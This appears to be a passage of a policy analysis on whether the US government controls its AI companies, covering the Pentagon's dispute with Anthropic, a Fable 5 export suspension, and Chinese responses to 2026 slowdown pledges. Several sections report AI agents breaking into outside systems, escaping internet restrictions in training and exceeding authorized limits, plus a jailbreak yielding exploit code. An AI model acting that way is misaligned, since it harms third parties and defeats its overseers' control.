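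The H200 decision supports the captured-government reading better than either of the others. Washington could have kept refusing, as it had for three years, but it let a rival buy the kind of hardware the controls were meant to withhold. The administration's defenders reply that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which would make the decision part of a joint strategy. The column is also an opinion piece and doesn't document what Nvidia's lobbyists asked for or whom they persuaded.

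### The Defense Department and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The dispute that followed is unusually well documented because Anthropic sued and the government had to produce its records. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

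In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on how the military could use Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress meant for hostile suppliers, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Biden had used the same act to make labs report on their training. A judge pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

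Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the six-month phase-out. Hegseth then forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The federal personnel office blocked Claude that day, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed within a week.

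The department designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

| | Defence procurement law (section 3252) | Federal supply chain law (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
| Whose sabotage or interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
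| Why the court thought the government had acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful; permanent injunction | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court distinguished the California ruling instead of rejecting it, so the injunction still stands. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). When the Washington judges earlier declined to suspend the designation, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during wartime, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States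 Department of War*.

Washington could use procurement to punish Anthropic but not to command it. MeriTalk reported that by June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology, and the California ruling did not require it to keep buying. Yet nothing in the court record shows that Anthropic gave up its two restrictions, and Hegseth never carried out the threat to compel it. Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's products. The day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about draft contract terms and wrote, "we are very close here". In April, according to press reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos.

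The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is strong evidence that American AI companies are not too powerful for the government to act against. It is also evidence against the idea that they have captured the government, unless a rival lab had captured the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, but the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI had asked for Anthropic's exclusion. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted AI for the armed forces, which fits the idea of a joint strategy between the government and AI companies, but Anthropic would not cooperate.

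Here a company set limits on the use of its own model, and the government pressed it to remove them. This shows that Washington has power over a lab. But a Chinese analyst interested in restraint would care more about what that power is used for, and this case offers no reassurance that Washington would use it to make AI safer.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was public and had stronger safeguards, while Mythos 5 was limited to a small number of trusted partners. Three days later Anthropic took both offline for all customers worldwide. The US government caused the shutdown, though it went further than the government had ordered.

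On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could obey only by cutting off Americans too.

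The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The company also complained that the government's letter had given no details of the danger. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government's technical case is not public, so outsiders can't judge whether the directive was justified.

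Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). If that is right, the episode shows how a legal order differs from a request. Anthropic could refuse the requests, but it complied with the order the same day, although it disagreed with it and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

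On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted by Fortune (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce dropped its licence requirement after the company made security commitments. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

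This case is hard to reconcile with the view that the US government is too weak to restrain its AI companies. Without any new AI law, an agency made a leading lab withdraw its best product and change it before bringing it back. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

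The suspension also counts against capture, since a company that controlled the Commerce Department would hardly have allowed it. It is less clear whether it counts against the joint-strategy reading. Washington held back an American model while, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese model could do what had caused the alarm. But the ban was aimed at foreigners, and someone who holds that reading would say it was meant to keep a powerful American tool from rivals.

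The controls governed who could use a finished model but left Anthropic free to train the next one. The government also did not publish a standard that other labs could follow. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the regulation as ad hoc and reported that OpenAI had limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

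Chinese media very probably covered both of Anthropic's conflicts with the government, but no Chinese analysis of either has been found. The conflicts fit badly with the claim that American AI is beyond state control, and better with Global Times' complaint, made about companies' ties to China, that American politicians use government contracts as a weapon.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating the AI industry. The next month, Curi (2026) revealed in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

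The FTC wants documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and plans to question their top executives, according to an anonymous source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Both companies' models had broken into or tried to enter outside computer systems that year. A subpoena compels a company to hand over information, but the FTC would still have to win a case or negotiate a settlement to change how a lab tests or releases its models.

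The investigation is therefore weak evidence for any of the readings so far. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on a White House AI task force that was, in Engadget's view, more concerned with American leadership than regulation, and in July his agency had taken a first step towards overriding state laws like Colorado's. He may still be serious about consumer protection. A costly settlement that the labs had opposed would be evidence against capture. A quiet end to the investigation would be inconclusive, because the FTC might have found no violation.

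### Why so lenient elsewhere?

The administration has enough power over AI companies to cost Nvidia billions of dollars and switch off Fable 5. Yet it also made pre-release testing voluntary, tried to block state laws, and settled for a voluntary accord with the companies in September 2026. This is partly due to limits in the law. Export law lets agencies control who receives a technology, and procurement law lets them choose suppliers, but neither was written to stop a company from training a dangerous model inside the United States. So the view that the government is weak has some merit if it refers only to the president's existing powers over training. Congress could fill that gap if it has the will.

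Companies spend money to influence whether Washington wants to restrain them. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and others. Yaqiu Wang of the University of Pennsylvania and Nicholas Bequelin of Yale complain about such spending in *Las empresas de IA antiestadounidenses de Estados Unidos*, a Project Syndicate article that appeared in Spanish in a Mexican newspaper. The sums show how much companies care about the outcome, but not how many votes the money changed.

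Appointments give companies a more direct route to influence. Sacks came to the White House from venture capital. Before him, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired a national commission on AI whose members included many industry insiders. In 2021 it called for much more military spending on AI and closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, as Transformer recounts. It also called for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, which would reduce some American manufacturers' sales. An official's background can suggest whose arguments he will find natural, but it doesn't reliably predict which company will benefit.

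The argument that regulation would hand victory to China may help the companies more than either money or jobs. Transformer's article draws on a forthcoming paper by its author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, which traces how the industry has used the idea of a race. In 2018, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Marc Andreessen later wrote, in an essay against safety regulation, that the greatest risk of AI was that China would use it to dominate the world. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling him that America "must win the AI war".

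Palantir and Scale AI also cited the need to counter China when they sought contracts and a larger military AI budget. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. During this period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won one worth $249 million.

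Companies found the argument useful, and policy often moved in the direction they wanted, but this history doesn't prove that they caused the policy. Transformer allows that some of the people who make the argument sincerely believe it, and officials had their own reasons to fear China. Companies have also used the argument for opposite ends. Amodei used it to call for tighter chip controls, which hurt Nvidia, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang reportedly used it against state AI laws. Its use therefore doesn't show which side, if either, controls the government.

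Wang and Bequelin argue that companies which seek privileged access to politicians to avoid ordinary regulation become dependent on whoever holds office. A government that hands out export licences, contracts and access to energy can also withhold them from companies that fall out of favour. On this view, which helps explain Anthropic's year, leniency and harsh treatment both come from the government's freedom to deal with each company separately. Bove likewise suggested that Anthropic had a reason to please the administration before its share offering, since the government might turn off its models again.

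### A Chinese newspaper on American double standards

In August 2026 the state-owned newspaper China Daily described the US government as harsh towards Chinese companies and gentle with American ones, after American officials and technology executives met and settled the details of a voluntary testing framework. According to its article *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), the framework exempted Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. American companies could therefore continue adapting these models and "distilling" them (using their outputs to train other models).

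China Daily discussed this alongside what it called a "three-pronged containment strategy" of restrictions on chips, chipmaking and cloud computing. American companies had reportedly opposed tighter rules on open-weight models, warning that they would give China the lead in open-source AI. The newspaper wrote that the White House, which had earlier vowed to ban China's open-source AI, "appears to have accepted that argument".

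The article states that companies argued for leniency and apparently got it. It implies that Washington acts against Chinese companies or holds back depending on what suits American ones, which is close to the captured-government reading. But the article also says that American technology giants can now absorb Chinese innovations and sell them on an enormous scale, and calls this "another front in the competition". This fits the joint-strategy reading better, because the companies' profit and the country's advantage coincide.

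The article treats the controls on chips and cloud services as a serious exercise of state power, so it doesn't support the view that the American government is weak. It doesn't consider Washington's treatment of Anthropic, which makes the contrast between foreign and domestic companies look clearer than it was. The exemption also helped Chinese developers, because it spared them an American safety test and kept their models available to American customers.

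## How did Chinese voices receive the American slowdown pledges of 2026?

Between July and September 2026, employees of the frontier labs, then their chief executives, and finally the White House pledged restraint. Chinese state media began responding to the executives within a day. Most of the critics they published accused the Americans of bad faith, and very few argued that Washington could not restrain the companies.

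### What the pledges bound anyone to do

In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to build better AI, but did not explain how. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. It bound nobody, because the employees asked their government to act and promised nothing themselves.

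Anthropic said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". The word "lawful" matters because competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, pointed out that China had spent the year closing the gap with America, building its own international AI body and betting on open-source models. On 8 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

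Dario Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" four days later. The news agency ANI (September 2026) listed his three steps: outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination within the industry on pace, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and said OpenAI would match that commitment. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment. The two labs had therefore promised to let outsiders observe their work, but the promise did not oblige them to slow down, even if an evaluator reported that they were moving too fast.

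Amodei also wanted to keep America ahead of China. He asked Washington to keep China from buying powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to act against smugglers and against the remote use of overseas data centres. He wrote that these measures, if they worked, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Global Times picked out this passage, and Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) repeated it. He accepted that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. Chinese critics who accused him of wanting to hold China back were describing an aim he had stated himself.

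On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press (September 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit (September 2026). The reported terms deal with how companies supervise themselves and don't limit how fast they develop AI.

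### "A club" without China

Global Times published an editorial on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, calling his proposal a "Cold War playbook" targeting China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026). CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that Global Times accused him of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" and added that leaving China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI. The point about risk doesn't depend on Amodei's motives, because a slowdown confined to American labs would do little about a dangerous model built elsewhere.

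China Daily's editorial of 14 September called the executives' statements a "coordinated play". It alleged that they aimed to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic about American AI, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The newspaper compared the companies' proposed coordination to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". According to *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, it also wanted China and the United States to cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone, and saw an opportunity in their planned talks on AI safety.

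The Foreign Ministry was milder. Guo Jiakun warned against fear-mongering that day and also said that all parties should promote the "open and inclusive development" of AI (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Global Times).

The Commerce Ministry was blunter, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", a remark Stan (2026) quotes from Global Times in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Stan observes that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal essay as though it were White House policy. The remark implies that Anthropic and the American government want the same thing, but the ministry gave no argument for this in the part Stan quotes.

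*People's Daily* published a commentary on 16 September under the pen name Zhong Sheng, which it often uses for foreign policy. The passages that Reuters reported, in The Straits Times' *AI is not a ‘monopoly of great powers’, China’s top newspaper says* (2026), concern distillation. The newspaper complained that Americans call distillation standard practice when their own companies do it and an "attack" when Chinese companies do. It accused the United States of seeking a monopoly and said China was willing to hold constructive talks. These passages do not show what the leadership thought of a slowdown, though some readers might take the commentary for the Party's answer to Amodei.

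Chinese officials shared some of Amodei's worries. On the day of the China Daily editorial, the Standardization Administration of China released an updated safety framework, drafted under the internet regulator's guidance. The framework described a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and called for vigilance in case humans lost control of the technology. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently.

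Beijing relies on legal duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed putting independent monitors inside companies. So the Chinese government could accept Amodei's diagnosis and still object to the method and to who had chosen it. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, wrote that Beijing instead wanted an equal seat when countries set AI standards.

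### Profit as the motive

Li Yong, a senior research fellow at the China Association of International Trade, linked the slowdown most directly to capital. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a Global Times report of 16 September (Qi, 2026), he called the technology giants' warnings "a packaged narrative for capital to protect its own interests". In his view, the companies had invested enormous sums without gaining an overwhelming lead and needed a face-saving excuse.

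Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, gave Global Times a different explanation. He said technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI look more powerful, mysterious and even dangerous than it is. He argued that once people believe AI will settle national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" instead of an ordinary business. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who had analysed Trump's Action Plan, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

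These accounts of the profit motive don't fit together well. China Daily thought the slowdown talk kept investors excited, while Li Yong thought it excused disappointing results. A company might use it for both, but neither Li nor the newspaper, as quoted, offered evidence such as what the companies had told their investors. Xiao's point is easier to check, since tighter chip controls would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But it doesn't show that Amodei was insincere, because he would have the same commercial interest if he were right about the danger.

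In *Silicon Valley risks spurring AI on with no rein in sight* (2026), China Daily columnist Li Yang wrote that investors reward scale, speed and market share, while safety work costs money, delays releases and may expose weaknesses. He was suspicious of executives who asked for mandatory rules while trying to influence their content. Large labs can afford expensive audits that smaller rivals can't, so rules designed by the leading companies might protect them from competition.

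Some American politicians had the same suspicion. In *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (China Daily, 2026), the columnist Zhou Shuchun reported that Vice-President JD Vance had described calls for stronger regulation as a "Trojan horse". Zhou took this to mean that the AI giants wanted rules to keep competitors out. He also conceded that fears of AI outpacing human control were "not entirely unfounded". His column was milder than the "coordinated play" editorial, which China Daily had published nine days earlier.

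### Who said Washington could not control the companies?

Li Yang comes closest to describing American AI development as driven by capital and beyond state control. He wrote that money and computing power were accumulating "at breathtaking speed" while the institutions meant to manage the consequences remained "fragmented and largely voluntary". But he also treats the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk as a case of state power constraining an American company. He seems to think that the US government can punish a lab but has not built institutions that would make AI safe. The court record of the Anthropic dispute supports his view that the government can punish a lab.

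A post from the state broadcaster CCTV, published about two weeks before Amodei's essay, similarly said that if Washington wanted to discuss rules, it first had to prove that they were "equally effective against its own companies". The post singled out Anthropic and asked whether the United States should not start by investigating its own companies. It called for independent audits of their "identification mechanisms", and for openness about what these were for, how far they reached and which rules governed them. According to the Center for American Progress, many observers thought the post set out Chinese conditions for the coming government talks. The post questions whether American rules bind American companies, but doesn't claim that they never could.

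The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, replied that the United States had already met most of this demand. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, the federal government had restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Illinois bill on frontier AI had become law. That reply overstates what the United States had done. The Illinois law doesn't require outside audits until January 2028, and the federal testing framework was still secret, as the think tank itself complained, so Chinese officials could not check whether it bound anyone.

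Other critics blamed Washington's priorities. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Global Times that containing China was taking up more of Washington's attention and could push safety aside. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, had just said that Congress would not lead in regulating AI safety, and two days later said companies could regulate themselves. Trump called AI alarmism a "hoax". Neither Johnson nor Trump claimed to have tried and failed to restrain the labs.

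The China Daily editorial even fits badly with the idea of a helpless government. It alleged that the executives were reacting partly to "regulatory pressure" from Washington, and companies have no reason to react to pressure from a government that can't hurt them.

| Objection to the slowdown pledges | Who raised it | Type of charge |
|---|---|---|
| They serve to hold China back or keep America ahead | The Commerce Ministry, the Global Times and China Daily editorials, several experts | Bad faith |
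| They serve companies and investors | The China Daily editorial, Li Yong, Liu Shaoshan, Li Yang | Bad faith |
| They leave China out of designing the rules | The Global Times and China Daily editorials | Unfairness |
| American institutions may not make companies comply | Li Yang and the CCTV post, in part | Lack of control |

Most of these critics say the pledges were made in bad faith, and their most common charge is that the pledges are meant to hold China back. A new American law would therefore not be enough to answer them.

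Most of this material comes from two English-language state newspapers, whose editors chose which experts to quote, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese specialists in general thought.

No Chinese comment on the White House accord has turned up. This is a little surprising, because anyone who thought American companies were beyond state control could easily have criticized an unenforceable accord signed in front of Trump. Li Yang's complaint about voluntary institutions appeared the day before the signing.

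No articles in Chinese academic journals on the September pledges have come to light either. The closest is an analysis by a research centre at Fudan University of an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause. It explains that Anthropic saw little point in one lab pausing alone, since competitors would overtake it and the world would not be much safer. The company therefore proposed that labs in several countries stop together, under conditions that others could verify. The centre inferred that both the United States and China would have to take part. It also said that Anthropic had built up an "AI safety narrative" from early on, but it explained the pause proposal more patiently than any of the newspapers did.

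### "No company will actually slow down"

"No company will actually slow down," the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Global Times. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." He thought American officials wanted to preserve their country's technological hegemony, and that the companies were using talk of a slowdown to put pressure on China. His account is nearly a full statement of the joint-strategy reading, including the claim that talk of restraint serves American dominance.

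OpenAI had already slowed down once when Ma spoke. In July its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The company then paused some of the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August 2026. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), then restarted it. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model.

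Anthropic also found that its models had broken into outside systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after that post, 9to5Mac reported. The Center for American Progress wrote in September that both companies had "largely restarted" training after strengthening their safeguards, and that neither had adopted a formal pause.

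OpenAI stopped again soon after Ma's interview. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI halted that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a finished model.) The Associated Press connected the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It is unclear from the available reports when that training resumed.

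The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

Taken literally, Ma's prediction failed within ten days, when OpenAI stopped work on its most valuable models while its competitors were free to continue. But OpenAI stopped because it had trouble controlling its own agents. Pacing the frontier would require a lab to hold back a model that worked as intended, and these pauses don't show that any lab would do that while its rivals kept going.

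Anthropic's record supports this narrower version of Ma's claim. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it promises to have as its models become more capable, and earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. A new version, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Less than seven months later, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down.

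The change doesn't prove that Amodei was a hypocrite, because asking everyone to slow down together made sense if Anthropic had concluded that pausing alone achieved little. But it does show that a lab with an unusually strong public commitment to safety withdrew a promise because of competition, and that nobody outside the company could stop it. No Chinese critic in the available record mentions the withdrawn pledge, although it is better evidence for Ma's view than any he offered.

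Amodei and Altman published further essays on 30 November, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Both said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had put them at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. If they are right, this counts against Ma's view more directly than a pause for repairs does. But they are describing their own companies, and the reports include no outside measurement of how much work the labs gave up. Amodei also proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which would not depend on his company's own claims.

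Senior Chinese AI experts answered the two men that week at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that restrictions should target systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with vested interests. His appeal to market forces fits awkwardly with the Party's doctrine on capital, since those forces include the investors whom the state is supposed to direct. Gong also wanted companies to be legally required to report incidents.

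In the reported remarks, the speakers mainly argued that China should not slow its own industry without good reason, and none disputed that the American labs had slowed down. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua scholar who chaired the session, said that even a sincere pledge faces a difficulty because the companies building the most advanced models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set.

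## Do Chinese analysts agree with one another?

Chinese specialists disagree about how much America's loose regulation of AI should matter in diplomacy. Some want the United States to control its own industry before it asks anything of China. Others think the two governments should negotiate anyway, on subjects narrow enough that each can keep its promises.

### Four proposals from May 2026

Several specialists published proposals during the week of Donald Trump's visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article, summarizes four of them. According to the article, they don't represent official policy, but they help to shape the debate in China.

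Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had argued eight months earlier that the "tech right" heavily influenced Trump's AI policy, but still favoured talks. She called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and suggested exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, crisis exercises, work on shared terminology, and a way for the governments to contact each other about AI incidents. She worried that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

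Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed on in November 2024, that nuclear weapons should stay under human control. In an essay for *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), he also proposed dividing nuclear systems and possible conflicts into separate decisions, so that officials could identify where AI would be too dangerous. He thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command was unrealistic.

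Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who has also written about the tech right, insisted on reciprocity. She was willing to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but said China would not accept being "folded passively" into compliance systems that America had designed alone. She wanted to limit the talks to high-risk problems such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so that "AI security" would not become an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange.

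The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank, argued that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It also argued that only China and the United States had the resources and influence to lead the world towards effective governance. Cai was warier of great-power leadership and said that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers.

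These measures ask less of Washington's control over companies than a general slowdown would.

| Measure | Who proposed it in May 2026 | What Washington would need from American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | Sun and Cai | Very little, since the government commands the weapons |
| Exchanges on how to test models | Xiao and Cai | Technical help, which willing labs could provide |
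| A channel for AI incidents | Xiao and Cai | Prompt and honest reports when something goes wrong |
| A general slowdown | None of the four | Every frontier lab holding back, with proof that it had |

The incident channel depends on companies noticing incidents promptly. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal. According to the state broadcaster's Chinese-language programme *World Weekly* (世界周刊), OpenAI noticed only during a review in August, and told Australia on 10 September. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead, Washington would have had nothing to pass on through the hotline until OpenAI noticed.

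### Those who wanted more from Washington first

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, published days before the summit, describes a less accommodating mood at unofficial meetings of Chinese and American experts. Some Chinese experts asked why a country without even a basic federal framework for AI kept trying to lead the safety discussion. Others said that if Americans really feared frontier AI, they should strengthen their own rules before continuing to race. American participants answered that California had SB 53 and that existing consumer protection law already applied to AI.

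Some Chinese observers also said that America negotiates limits on others when its lead in a technology is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. This complaint is about American motives and is close to the joint-strategy reading.

Some Chinese experts were also suspicious of technical cooperation. They feared that joint evaluations would let Americans gather intelligence on Chinese companies, especially through "white-box" inspections, in which examiners can see a model's weights, code or training data. But promises would be hard to verify without such access. Xiao's and Cai's proposals partly avoid this problem, because two governments can compare testing methods without giving each other access to their models.

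In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment saw room for such exchanges but warned that knowing how to test for a dangerous capability can help a country build it. He also said Chinese labs test for extreme risks far less than American labs. Chinese labs have many legal obligations, so they do little voluntary testing beyond what is required, while American labs have had few obligations and put more effort into voluntary tests. If he is right, Chinese experts who correctly say that their country has more binding rules may still be wrong to assume that its labs are better prepared for catastrophic risks.

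The experts also disagreed about whether American policy would last. Many of those Geopolitechs describes doubted that an agreement would survive a change in Congress or the White House. Sun was more hopeful, and took statements after the leaders' 2025 meeting in Busan as a sign that both American parties saw the need to engage China on AI. His reading was generous, since official AI talks had lapsed after Trump returned to office.

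### Who directs American AI?

Even scholars who favour talks describe the American system differently. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, writing in the same collection as Sun, says that America relies on "a handful of large technology enterprises" for the technical work of building general AI. In his account, the government plans, funds basic research and regulates safety. He worries that concentrating so much computing power and data in a few companies could commit the country to one technical path, and he rejects a simple contrast between a market-led America and a state-led China. Lu doesn't claim that these companies have escaped government control, though depending on so few of them could weaken a government's position.

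Qi Haotian, another contributor, writes that on the American side "restraint has been institutionalized" through a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. Senior officials must review certain weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The directive governs the military and contains little about commercial labs. Still, Qi credits an American institution with restraining AI, which few other Chinese writers in the available record do.

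Three research assistants at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, where Cai is deputy director, describe American companies as influential but say the state decides whether and on what terms they can sell. The center's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) treats American chip policy as a compromise between Nvidia's wish for Chinese customers and Washington's fear that China will catch up. Washington had reportedly approved sales of H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, with a limit of 75,000 each. The chips had to pass through the United States for testing.

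### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to start government talks on AI. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks were meant to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. According to CGAIG, he also said that America could discuss AI with China "because we are in the lead", and that it would put American values into its best practices and spread them around the world, which is the kind of arrangement Cai had just ruled out.

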